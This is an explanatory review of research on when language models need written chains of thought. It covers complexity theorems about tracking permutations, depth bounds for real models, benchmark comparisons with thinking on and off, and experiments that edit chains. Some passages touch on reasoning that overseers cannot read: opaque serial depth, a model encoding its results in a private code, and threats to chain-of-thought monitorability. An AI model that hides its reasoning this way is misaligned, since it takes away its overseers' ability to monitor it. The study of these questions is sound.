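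The Depth theorem is about getting a similar chain more cheaply. Suppose that a fixed-depth process, such as a small network that drafts all the steps at once, imitates the model's chains. Let η be the average distance between the imitations and the real chains, measured as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two processes give to any set of chains. It is 0 if they produce the same chains equally often and 1 if they have none in common. Then

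model's accuracy − ceiling ≤ η.

If a model is right 90% of the time on a task with a ceiling of 50%, η must be at least 0.4. He and colleagues prove this by replacing the model's own chains with the imitations, which can change accuracy by at most η. The imitations don't depend on the original chains, so by the Necessity theorem accuracy with them is at most 50%. The chain of an accurate model must therefore build on itself over a number of rounds that grows with the input. A chain of fixed length cannot raise accuracy above the ceiling, and neither can a text diffusion model, which drafts a whole text and revises it, if the number of revisions is fixed.

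Once the chain is finished, a fixed-depth circuit given the question and the chain could answer at least as accurately as the model (the Locality theorem). The proof is that the model reads off its answer in one more pass, which is itself such a circuit. All the work that needs a growing sequence must therefore be in the chain. The chain's contents also affect how easily another model can check it. A checker can verify all the steps in parallel in one pass if the chain gives the order of the cups after every swap, but if it gives only the final order, a one-pass checker would have to be able to solve the problem itself.

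None of the theorems requires the chain to be readable, to describe accurately how the model reached its answer, or even to be text. They also hold if a network feeds vectors of numbers from one pass into the next, as in latent reasoning. They therefore support the claim that some tasks need computation in sequence, but not that a model has to write anything down. Text may still need more steps, because a token holds very little while a long vector can hold many partial results. With vectors, a network could in principle process *n* moves in about log *n* passes by combining moves in pairs. He et al. conjecture, without proof, that a written chain for A5 needs at least about *n*/log *n* tokens.

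### What small transformers did on A5

He and colleagues tested the theory on transformers with 2, 4 or 8 layers, which they trained from scratch on lists of random moves. Models that learned to write the state after every move had an accuracy of 1.000 on A5 at every length from 8 to 128. When they replaced these chains of states with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 0.015 and 0.019, about the same as guessing (0.0167). In a separate test, they trained models with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer. These models got 71% to 80% of 32-move lists right with their chains and under 2% without them.

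These models had learned to take the answer from the chain, so erasing the chain doesn't show what a model trained without one could do. He and colleagues therefore trained other models to answer in a single pass. They gave these models the correct state after every move as a training target, so that a lack of guidance could not explain a failure. On A5, accuracy collapsed at 16 moves with 2 layers and at 64 moves with 4 layers. With 8 layers it was still 0.886 at 64 moves. The 2-, 4- and 8-layer models could follow the state reliably for about 8, 30 and 110 moves.

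He and colleagues interpret these numbers as the most sequential steps that one pass can perform. But a network that follows 110 moves with 8 layers must be combining many moves at once instead of applying one per layer, and each doubling of the depth nearly quadrupled the number of moves the network could follow. The experiment supports the claim that a fixed number of layers can follow only a limited number of moves, but it also shows that a few layers can follow many moves if the training suits the task.

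He and colleagues trained 4-layer models to write the state only after every second move, or less often, and none did better than guessing. This failure is probably due more to training than to depth. The theorems don't predict it, since a chain half as long as the list still grows with the list, and applying two moves in one pass should be easy when networks of this size can follow 30.

### Failing without a chain on tasks that don't need one

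For comparison, He and colleagues used two groups that also have 60 moves but a ceiling of 1. One is the clock. The other, A4 × Z5, combines a five-position dial with four cups that are rearranged by an even number of swaps. A shallow circuit can solve the four cups in stages. Four cups can be divided into two pairs in three ways, and each move either leaves these three divisions alone or shifts them round in a cycle. A circuit can track these shifts by counting, like minutes on a clock. Once it has done this for every point on the list, it can work out the rest by counting too. The five-cup problem can't be broken into stages like this.

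The small transformers that answered directly solved the clock at 128 moves but got only a quarter of the lists right for the four cups and the dial. They had learned the part that needs a single round of counting, which narrows the answer to four candidates, and they guessed among those. They did not learn a fixed-depth solution, although one exists.

He and colleagues also gave the problems to Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open reasoning models. They described the states as named orientations of an object and listed where each rotation in the problem leads from each orientation. The models could write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning. The table shows the results for the largest model, Qwen3-32B, on lists of four moves, next to those for the small transformers.

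| Task | Ceiling | Small transformers answering directly, 128 moves | Qwen3-32B with its chain, 4 moves | Qwen3-32B with filler instead, 4 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock (Z60) | 1 | all right | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Four cups and a dial (A4 × Z5) | 1 | a quarter right | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| Five cups, even moves only (A5) | 1/60 | guessing rate | 0.62 | 0.01 |

He et al. expected filler to make almost no difference on the two groups with a ceiling of 1, but report that they were wrong. Without its chain, Qwen3-32B did no better on the clock than on A5. Filler also lowered its accuracy on a task that only required counting marked items in a text, by 2 percentage points at the shortest length and 80 at the longest. The theorems put an upper limit on accuracy without the chain, but they don't guarantee a minimum.

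Four moves are also far too few to use up a large network's layers, since a 2-layer transformer can follow eight. The small transformer did have an advantage, because it had learned the effect of every move in training, while Qwen3 had to look it up in the prompt. The prompt also didn't mention that one of the tasks was equivalent to addition, so Qwen3 would have had to notice this before it could use the shortcut. Still, the most likely explanation is that Qwen3 had never learned a one-pass method for these problems, although such methods exist. A model's failure without its chain therefore doesn't prove that a task is serial. He and colleagues also erased chains on mathematics benchmarks, but nobody knows the best score a model could get on those in one pass, so the losses don't show whether the problems are serial.

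### How deep real models are

These theorems depend only on whether depth stays fixed or grows with the input, not on its actual value. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind quantify depth to find out how much reasoning a model could do where nobody can read it. They define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation between two points that people can interpret. In an ordinary language model those points are the tokens, so the measure is the depth of one forward pass.

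Brown-Cohen and colleagues count elementary operations instead of layers, because researchers disagree about what a layer is. Adding or multiplying two numbers counts as one operation, and so does applying a function to a single number. Operations that run in parallel count as one. A neuron with four inputs has a depth of 4: one for the multiplications, two for adding the four products in pairs, and one for the function that produces its output. Strictly, the depth of a network is that of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same thing. Nobody can find that circuit in practice, so they give upper bounds on depth.

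For Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum prompt length, the bounds range from 4,490 operations for the version with 1 billion parameters to 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. The largest model's bound is 11,322 + 20 × log₂ *T*, where *T* is the number of tokens, so doubling the prompt adds only 20 operations to it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that computes upper bounds on depth automatically, though its results for Gemma 3 are about 28% higher than those they worked out by hand. It gave 11,268 for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, which has 91 billion parameters but uses only 11 billion of them to process each token. They used a prompt of 512 tokens for the mixture-of-experts model and the maximum length for Gemma, but length accounts for only about 130 of the difference between the two results. Because both are upper bounds,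 they are some evidence, but not proof, that the mixture-of-experts model is shallower.

A large share of the operations counted in a depth of 11,662 are additions inside a single layer, so the figure doesn't mean 11,662 steps of reasoning. To show that a task needs a chain, one would also have to know that the task's minimum depth is greater than the model's, and nobody knows the minimum depth of a typical mathematics problem. The problem about the price of an orange takes four dependent operations, far fewer than any of these bounds, yet ChatGPT got it wrong without written working.

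### The unproved assumption

The ceiling of 1/60 for A5 depends on TC0 and NC1 being different. In September 2026, He and colleagues described this as an open question and the only unproved assumption in their work. In the following months, AI systems solved many famous problems in neighbouring areas. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reported that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 major open problems in early October. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on Fortnow's website, lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, none of which is about TC0 and NC1. In late November, OpenAI and Anthropic both proved that VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI proved exactly how fast the number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply matrices must grow, as described in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026). Both results concern arithmetic circuits,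 whose gates add and multiply numbers, and neither shows that TC0 and NC1 differ.

The assumption that TC0 and NC1 differ could be false. In October OpenAI's models disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*), a conjecture many theorists had relied on, under which a basic logic problem takes exponentially long in the worst case. If TC0 and NC1 are the same, fixed-depth circuits could track five cups perfectly and the ceiling for A5 would be 1. The three theorems would still hold, because they relate accuracy to the ceiling whatever its value, but they would need a harder example. One candidate is planning in a world with chance events. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that even circuits of logarithmic depth can't solve this planning problem if other widely believed conjectures are true.

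One version of the theory needs no unproven assumption. If a network stores every value with a fixed number of bits, as real networks do, its forward pass is in AC0. Mathematicians have proved that AC0 circuits do barely better than chance at telling whether a long random string contains an odd number of 1s. Yet when He and colleagues trained small transformers to solve this problem in one pass, 15 of 18 runs got at least 99.7% right. The two results are consistent because ordinary precision is enough to count the 1s in a short string, and the proof applies only to strings too long for the network to count them accurately.

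### When the limits take effect

This gap between proof and practice can be enormous. Chen, Peng and Wu proved a limit in 2024 that also needs no unproved assumption. It concerns a chain of lookups in which each result determines where to look next. A transformer with *L* layers must fail at a chain of *L* such lookups if

*H* × *d* × *p* ≤ *n*^(1/2^(4*L*)),

where *H* is the number of attention heads (parallel copies of the attention operation) in each layer, *d* is how many numbers each head handles, *p* is the number of bits per number and *n* is the length of the prompt. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, calculated when this would apply to Qwen-2.5-7B, an older and smaller model in the Qwen family. It has 28 layers, and *H* × *d* × *p* is 28 × 128 × 16 = 57,344. The prompt would need at least 57,344^(2^112) tokens, which is about 10^(10^34.4). Just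 writing that number down would take more than 10³⁴ digits. The prompts in Kurtulush's experiments had between about 100 and 1,000 tokens.

The limits from He and colleagues also hold only for inputs that are long enough, and the required length depends on the network. Nobody has calculated this length for a real model. The researchers' 8-layer transformer was right on 64-move lists about 53 times as often as random guessing would be, which is consistent with the theory only because 64 moves are too few for the limit to apply.

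Seventeen rounds of pairing are enough to track the cups through 131,072 moves, and Qwen-2.5-32B has 64 layers. If each round takes one or two layers, a network of that depth has enough layers to track all the moves in a single pass. The theorems therefore don't explain why current models fail at short lists of moves without a chain of thought.

Assigning a complexity class to a benchmark is also misleading, because complexity classes describe how a task's demands grow as its inputs get longer without limit. Kurtulush labels GSM8K, a collection of arithmetic word problems, P-complete, which puts it among the tasks that theorists believe benefit least from parallel work, but GSM8K problems have only two to eight steps. Kurtulush calls the labels heuristic. When a language model sorted individual questions from five benchmarks by type of computation, its agreement with Kurtulush's classification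 was only 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The theorems still imply that, if TC0 and NC1 differ, any given transformer that answers A5 problems directly will do no better than guessing at some lengths. More training, more filler or a vote among many answers won't change this, and extra layers only increase the length at which it fails. A substitute that handles A5 at every length must take more sequential steps as the list grows. It could take them in text, in latent reasoning, or in a ten-line program that keeps the order of the cups in memory.

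The theory also suggests what to expect at practical lengths, even where no theorem guarantees it. Accuracy without a chain should fall sharply as the list gets longer, though at longer lengths for a deeper network, while accuracy with a chain should stay high. The small transformers in He and colleagues' work fit this pattern on A5. Qwen3-32B does not, because its accuracy fell sharply with a chain too, from 0.62 at four moves to 0.04 at sixteen. A chain lets a model work through a long list, but the model still has to get every step right.

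## Scores with written reasoning switched on and off

The theorems do not apply to problems of ordinary length, so researchers measure what a chain contributes by giving the same model the same questions twice, once allowing it to write steps and once requiring an immediate answer. The gap is the score with steps minus the score without them, in percentage points. A large gap shows that this model needed its steps under these conditions, but not that the task requires them. For example, Qwen3-32B failed the clock problem without its chain, although a one-pass method exists.

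### Large gains in mathematics, small ones elsewhere

In published experiments, writing out reasoning before answering has helped mainly with symbolic tasks, mathematics and logic. For *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared chains of thought with direct answers, in 1,218 experiments. Written reasoning raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 points on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.1% without it and 56.8% with it.

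Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. Written reasoning added as much as 66.9 points on GSM8K's word problems, almost nothing on questions about common sense or reading comprehension, and nothing overall on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. The MuSiQue result is less surprising given the evidence that networks can follow short chains of facts from layer to layer within a single pass.

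Sprague and colleagues looked at which questions benefit from written reasoning within one benchmark, MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Up to 95% of the total gain came from questions with an equals sign in the question or in the model's response. This marker is simple but imperfect, because an equals sign in the response shows that the model calculated, so questions are sorted partly by how the model answered them.

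Kurtulush repeated the comparison in 2026 with predictions registered in advance, although some results for the smallest model were already available at registration. The three models date from 2024 and were not trained to think before answering. They could write at most 32 tokens for a direct answer on most benchmarks, and at most 2,048 when writing out steps. Each cell of the table gives the percentage of correct answers without written steps, then with them.

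| Benchmark | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 23.1 → 91.1 | 13.8 → 73.6 | 39.9 → 93.8 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 16.8 → 84.3 | 4.7 → 63.3 | 31.9 → 87.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 74.1 → 78.7 | 68.8 → 71.3 | 82.0 → 84.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 90.5 → 90.5 | 82.2 → 85.5 | 94.5 → 95.2 |
| HumanEval (short Python functions) | 74.4 → 45.7 | 51.8 → 61.0 | 62.2 → 85.4 |

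Writing out reasoning steps raised scores by 54 to 68 points on GSM8K and MATH, and by 0 to 4.6 points on MMLU and ARC. Kurtulush had predicted that the steps would lower MMLU scores, but they did not.

Within GSM8K, written steps made more difference on longer problems. Without them, Qwen-2.5-32B got 54% right on problems with two or three calculations, 18% on those with four to six, and 7% on those with seven or more, though there were only 14 problems that long. With written steps, it never fell below 91%. This is roughly what the theory suggests for practical lengths, but Kurtulush counted calculations, and not every calculation in a word problem depends on the one before.

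Kurtulush also ran the models on GSM-Symbolic, a version of the benchmark with new names and numbers. The gap stayed at 60 to 65 points, so remembering answers from the original benchmark does not explain it. But the direct score of Qwen-2.5-32B fell from 39.9% to 30.4%, which suggests that as much as a quarter of the original score had depended on familiar problems.

Written reasoning can change which questions a model answers correctly without changing its score. On ARC, Qwen-2.5-7B scored the same with and without written steps, but it got 39 questions right only with the steps and another 39 right only without them. Together, these are nearly a tenth of the 800 questions. Some of these differences may mean little, since almost any change of prompt will change some answers.

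Kurtulush's explanation that the gains follow the serial depth of the task has weaker support than the gains themselves. Kurtulush and the language model that classified the questions had an agreement score of only 0.29, below the registered target of 0.7. They agreed on 96% of GSM8K questions and 87% of MATH questions, but on only 1.5% of ARC questions. The disagreement on ARC matters less because both competing labels describe shallow tasks.

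The HumanEval results deserve little weight. Writing out steps lowered the score by 28.7 points for a model with 7 billion parameters, but raised it by 9.1 points at 8 billion and 23.2 at 32 billion. This is hard to attribute to model size, because the first two models are almost the same size and come from different companies. Oddly, Qwen-2.5-7B also scored higher than the much larger Qwen model when both answered directly. The direct condition allowed 256 tokens of code, and a program is already a series of steps, so the test compares writing code immediately with explaining it first.

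An earlier draft of the study contained some misread answers. Correcting them reduced Qwen-2.5-32B's gain on HumanEval, which had been larger than its gains in mathematics. Kurtulush's breakdown by difficulty still implies a direct score of about 16% for that model, while the main results give 62.2%, so the breakdown probably contains the old scores.

### Tasks on which thinking seems to hurt

Since 2025, many open models have let users turn thinking on or off, so experimenters can compare the same model with and without it. Several comparisons from 2026 report that thinking lowers scores outside mathematics. Some of these losses look real, but others probably come from how the experimenters ran the tests.

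Theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel, is the most striking case. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, used three benchmarks. ToMATO asks about the mental states of people in a conversation, and ToMBench covers a broad range of beliefs, desires and emotions. HiToM asks about beliefs nested up to four deep, such as where Anna thinks that Ben thinks that Carl has looked for something. The results for two Qwen3 models point in every direction:

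| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B, thinking off | Qwen3-8B, on | Qwen3-32B, off | Qwen3-32B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMATO | 0.705 | 0.648 | 0.732 | 0.714 |
| ToMBench | 0.674 | 0.729 | 0.754 | 0.775 |
| HiToM | 0.558 | 0.481 | 0.586 | 0.680 |

Users cannot turn off reasoning in OpenAI's o3, but they can set its effort level. The model scored 0.838 on HiToM at the lowest effort and 0.693 at the highest. Gong and colleagues conclude that long deliberation makes reasoning collapse on complex social questions.

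Another possible explanation is that some responses were cut off before the model gave an answer. Gong and colleagues limited output to 2,048 tokens wherever they could. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on HiToM cluster at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, which is about where that limit would fall at four or five characters per token. A response cut off before the answer gets no credit, even if the reasoning was going well, and more reasoning effort makes a cutoff more likely.

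In another experiment, Gong and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B after 1,500 tokens of thinking and made it answer. Its score on HiToM rose from 0.481 to 0.706, well above its score in either mode. They take this as evidence for moderate thinking, but we would also expect the rise if the model had often failed to finish.

The limit may not account for everything. On ToMATO, stopping Qwen3-32B after 1,000 tokens raised its score only to 0.728, still no better than with thinking off, so thinking seems to add nothing on that benchmark. On HiToM, some written work helps. With thinking off, a prompt asking for steps raised Qwen3-32B's score from 0.525 to 0.647 and DeepSeek-V3's from 0.665 to 0.723. That makes sense if each layer of belief builds on the one inside it.

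Sentiment analysis, the classification of texts by the feeling they express, is among the least serial language tasks. In *Task Complexity Matters*, Huang and Wang (2026) tested seven models with thinking on and off. They measured performance by F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds. On film reviews that are either positive or negative, thinking changed the score by between −0.9 and +2.1 points. When the models had 27 emotions to choose from, thinking raised the scores of six of the seven by 1.1 to 16.0 points.

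The paper's abstract also reports a loss of 19.9 points on the film reviews, but this compares DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, two models with different training. The difference disappears when both models get examples in the prompt.

Labelled examples in the prompt can replace much of the thinking. Magistral, the model from the French company Mistral that gained 16 points, went from 22.0 without thinking to 38.0 with it on the 27 emotions. With examples and no thinking, it reached 35.0. On product reviews with five grades, it scored 66.1 without thinking, 78.3 with thinking, and 81.6 with examples and no thinking. Perhaps thinking helped Magistral partly by settling where "annoyance" ends and "anger" begins, which examples can do as well. That doesn't require a long sequence of dependent steps. Thinking also made Magistral take 54 times as long per text on the emotions when the prompt included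 examples.

In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) asked Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B whether each of 800 strings was a palindrome, the same forwards and backwards. Without examples in the prompt, thinking raised accuracy from 0.919 to 0.955. With four examples, it lowered accuracy from 0.952 to 0.886. This drop came from missed palindromes rather than false positives, as the model recognised 77% of real palindromes with thinking on and 91% with it off. Google's Gemma4-31B did about equally well in both modes on four easy character tasks, where it had little room to improve.

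These scores don't establish whether thinking helps or hurts on palindromes, because switching it on or off also changes the template around the prompt and the length of the output. Larni and colleagues point this out, and they treat the switch as a setting that users have, not as a controlled experiment on reasoning.

More thinking often doesn't help on LogiQA2, a set of logic questions. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, found that ordinary models answered 58.4% of its questions correctly and thinking models 54.1%, although thinking models scored higher on four of the study's six benchmarks. A language model acting as judge found that ordinary models skipped necessary steps in 34% of their LogiQA2 responses, compared with 20% for thinking models. Nyandwi and colleagues suggest that recognising the form of an argument is often enough to answer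 these questions.

But these were mostly separate models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, not one model in two modes. The ordinary models could also write out their working, and on mathematics problems the judge found explicit planning in at least 84% of their responses. The LogiQA2 result therefore compares two ways of writing steps. It is evidence against long deliberation on such questions, but it doesn't show whether a model could answer them without writing any steps.

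### When a model cannot stop

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) reports the largest gap in any of these studies, but also the least informative. Kimi-K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had to label 100 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. It got 79% right when it wrote out its reasoning and 3% when told to give just the label. On GSM8K, its score fell from 96% to 2%.

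To check whether the answer format was causing Kimi's failures, Basu and Chakraborty tried three versions of the direct prompt, each stricter about the form of the reply. Kimi scored 0% with all three. They concluded that the model cannot produce correct answers without working through its steps.

The sentiment score suggests the opposite. Random guessing would get about half of the reviews right, and so would always answering "positive". A model that answered every time could get 97% wrong only by identifying the right label and giving the opposite. Almost all of Kimi's replies must therefore have contained no answer that the grading program could count. The model may have started reasoning anyway and reached its output limit, or it may have put its answer where the program did not check. The score of 0% on stricter prompts makes this kind of fault more likely.

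Other models' scores also show that the task hardly requires written steps. On the same sentences, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 1 point lower with written steps and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 5 points lower. With 100 examples, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

The same study also shows that a score gap can come largely from something other than written reasoning. On medical exam questions, the prompt for steps raised the score of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, by 76 points. But in 62% of its responses to medical questions, the model gave only a letter, with no steps. Even if it answered all the other questions correctly, they would account for only 38 points. At least half the gain must therefore have come from questions where the reply contained no reasoning.

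Kimi is an extreme example of a general problem with switching reasoning off. A model trained only to answer after reasoning hasn't been trained to answer directly. If it fails with reasoning switched off, the cause may be that lack of training, or a reply in the wrong format, rather than the task requiring reasoning. A fairer comparison would use a model trained to answer directly, like the small transformers that learned to track the five cups in one pass.

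Prompt wording also affects scores, even for models that have no trouble answering directly. Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026), in *Post-Reasoning*, told models to state the answer at once and then justify it. Although the justification came too late to inform the answer, the instruction raised scores in about 85% of 117 combinations of model and benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, rose from 27.5% to 37.2%. Qwen3.5-9B gained 15 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

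A plain "just give the answer" instruction can understate how well a model does without written reasoning, sometimes by ten points or more. That would be enough to erase every gap in Kurtulush's results for MMLU and ARC, but not the gaps in mathematics. On GSM8K, the same instruction changed scores by about 2 points at most among the ten open models that Sin and colleagues tested, and the gap there is more than 50 points.

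Contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data, distorts the comparison in the opposite direction. ARC-Challenge contains only questions that two simple programs got wrong, and in 2018 no system scored significantly above the 25% or so expected from guessing. Kurtulush's models score 82% to 95% without written reasoning. They are better models, but their training data probably also included the questions, which have been online for years. Written reasoning can't improve a model's score on questions whose answers it has memorized. A gap near zero on an old public benchmark is therefore poor evidence that the questions were easy to answer in one pass when they were new.

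A chain of up to 2,048 tokens uses far more computation than a reply of 32. Sprague and colleagues note that a fair comparison would give both methods the same amount of computation, for instance by combining the answers to several direct prompts. Kurtulush accepts that the experiment cannot separate the benefit of written steps from that of extra computation. The breakdown by number of calculations helps somewhat, because the direct score falls on longer problems while the token limit stays the same, but it cannot show what the model would do with the same computation in another form.

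### How better base models move the boundary

Most of these scores come from small open models or from models well behind the best of late 2026. Several of the leading models cannot run with thinking off, so what is known about their ability to answer without written reasoning comes partly from a different measurement, made before they are trained to reason.

That earlier stage is pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. The result is called a base model. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of the intelligence of modern AI comes from this stage and that later techniques mainly harness it. Pachocki, who is OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to compare their base models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. For a text of *N* tokens,

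log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × the sum of log *p*,

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Lower is better.

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI's figures are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the logarithms are natural ones, the typical probability of the right token rose from 40% to 47% between the last two models. Many tokens are easy for any model, so a small improvement in the average can hide a large one on the hard tokens.

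Pachocki also says that a chain of thought does not reduce perplexity, which makes the measure useful here. The model predicts each token in one forward pass from the text before it, without writing any reasoning first. Suppose a test in a code file checks that a function returns 632 when given 347 and 285. A model that gives 632 a high probability has done the sum, or recalled it, in a single pass. A model that predicts such tokens better is therefore better at answering directly. But perplexity also falls when a model learns naming habits or common phrases, so it doesn't measure how many steps the model can take without written reasoning.

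*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines OpenAI's data for 13 models, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in November 2026 that the ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence for the same link.

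Any list of tasks that need written steps therefore applies only to particular models at a particular time. Without written working, Qwen-2.5-32B gets most GSM8K problems wrong when they need more than about three calculations. A better base model should manage more. Qwen3.5-27B, a newer and slightly smaller model, scored 46.7% on GSM8K when answering directly in Sin and colleagues' tests, compared with 39.9% for Qwen-2.5-32B in Kurtulush's. The prompts differed, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is in the expected direction.

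Even so, models keep getting better at using written reasoning, which suggests that it is not becoming obsolete. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that when the perplexity of their base models stays the same, open reasoning models' scores on a general index of capabilities still rise about half as fast as those of the best open models (52%, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%). That progress must come from something other than better prediction, mainly later training. Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate holds for the leading closed models.

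Because both scores are rising, the gap between them on a benchmark depends largely on which one still has room to rise. From Qwen-2.5-7B to Qwen-2.5-32B, the direct score on GSM8K rises by 17 points, while the score with steps rises by less than 3 because that score is already above 90%. The gap shrinks by 14 points, though the larger model is no worse at using its steps. On harder problems, the direct score has much more room to rise. Qwen3.5-27B answered nearly half of GSM8K correctly when answering directly, but scored only 8% and 11% on two rounds of HMMT, a contest run by Harvard and MIT students.

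## Whether the content of the written steps matters

If a model scores higher with written reasoning than without it, the writing helped, but the scores don't show why. The steps might carry results from one pass to the next, as a running list of cup positions does. They might only give the network more tokens to compute on, in which case a row of dots would work as well. Or only a few of the steps might matter. Researchers test these possibilities by editing the chain of steps and checking whether the answer changes. Their results can look contradictory, partly because people use them to argue about four different properties of a chain.

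### Four properties of a chain

In the problem about apples and oranges, a correct chain goes through 3, 18, 30 and 12 dollars to reach the answer, 6. A model needs its chain if it does worse without it. It needs a particular step if deleting that step changes the answer. It needs the meaning of the words if it would do worse with text that means something else or nothing. A chain is faithful if it describes what produced the answer.

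None of these properties guarantees another. Suppose a model gets the answer 6 only after writing a hundred dots. The chain is necessary, but the model would still get 6 with any one dot removed, and the dots are meaningless and don't describe how it found the answer. Another model might find the answer in a single pass and then accurately describe how it did so. That chain is faithful, but the model would give the same answer without it.

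A model could also write its results in a private code, with "violin" for 18 and "Tuesday" for 12. Its answer would then depend on the word "violin", but not on the word's English meaning. A model's answer can also depend on a written step when the model doesn't need the chain. Suppose a model would answer 6 if asked directly, but uses any written steps it is given. If somebody deletes the sentence in which the buyer gets 20 back and so spends 30, the model may subtract the apples' 18 from 50 instead of 30 and answer 16.

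If the chain gives every result twice in different words, the model may need the results without needing any particular sentence. A chain can also be useful but unfaithful. Suppose the prompt contains a note that the answer is 6, and the note leads the model to write steps that arrive at 6 without mentioning it. If changing a number in those steps changes the answer, the model is using their meaning, even though the chain leaves out the note's influence.

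*State over Tokens* (2025) names part of this distinction. It calls the symbols "reasoning tokens" when considering how they carry a computation's state from one pass to the next, and "reasoning text" when considering how a person reads them. "Violin" works as a reasoning token but makes no sense as reasoning text.

### Erasing, cutting and shuffling

Besides testing small transformers on the five cups, He and colleagues edited the chains that larger models wrote for ordinary mathematics problems. They used Qwen3-32B and three models trained on R1's output, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. After a model wrote its chain, they changed the chain and made the model answer without further reasoning.

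Erasing the chain lowered accuracy by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Qwen3-32B lost 82 points on the 2024 AIME and 69 on the 2025 AIME. Four ways of erasing the chain, including replacing it with filler, gave results within 11 points of each other, so what replaced the chain mattered little. The models still solved 13% to 33% of MATH-500 without their chains, and the largest model solved the most. They need their chains for most of these problems, although, as with switching thinking off, part of the loss may come from a lack of training in answering directly.

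When He and colleagues kept only the beginning of the chain, accuracy depended on whether that part already stated the answer. These are the results for Qwen3-32B on the 2024 AIME:

| Share of the chain kept | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.600 |
| Share of problems whose answer is in the kept part | 0.158 | 0.383 | 0.683 |

AIME answers are whole numbers up to 999, so some will appear in the text by chance. Even so, the table is good evidence that the model's answers were not fixed at the start. If they had been, the model would have been right far more than 13% of the time after a quarter of the chain. But in about two-thirds of the problems, the answer had appeared before the last quarter, so that quarter served at most as a check. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) also describes redundant steps after the answer has settled, though its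 clearest comparison covers only 73 cases.

Shuffling the sentences of a finished chain changed accuracy by at most 0.045 on every model and benchmark. This result can't show whether the order of the steps matters for reaching the answer, because the shuffle happens after the model has written them. A sentence such as "so the answer is 204" is still in the shuffled text, and the model only has to find it. Testing whether order matters would require disturbing the steps while the model is still writing.

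Shuffling the individual tokens was as harmful as erasing the chain. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell to 0 on AIME and 0.333 on MATH-500, although 33% to 45% of the shuffled chains still contained the answer. He and colleagues say this is because the model cannot put the tokens back in order in one pass. A simpler explanation is that the chain contains many other numbers and, after shuffling, nothing marks 204 as the answer. In the cup chains of He and colleagues' small transformers, the final order could be identified after shuffling only if the chain had repeated it 2*n* + 1 times for a list of *n* moves, often enough to stand out from the earlier orders. Under either explanation, a chain needs more than the right words to help these models.

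The same pattern held in 19 versions of Qwen3 models given further reinforcement learning, some rewarded for right answers and others at random.

### Wrong numbers and irrelevant text

Other experimenters alter a model's chain of thought and then let the model continue writing. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) introduced several such tests, including adding mistakes and paraphrasing.

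*Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) gave 13 models the first steps of solutions to GSM8K problems, sometimes with the steps damaged, and asked the models to finish. For each kind of damage, it compared accuracy on 100 problems with accuracy when the steps were undamaged. The table gives the average change in percentage points, and the change for the smallest model and one of the largest.

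| Damage to the partial solution | Average of 13 models | Ministral 3B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong arithmetic result | −18.0 | −58 | −7 |
| Changed units | −8.6 | −33 | −8 |
| A false equation attributed to the problem's author | −2.8 | −7 | 0 |
| Missing steps | −2.2 | −15 | 0 |
| Irrelevant extra steps | −0.4 | −6 | 0 |

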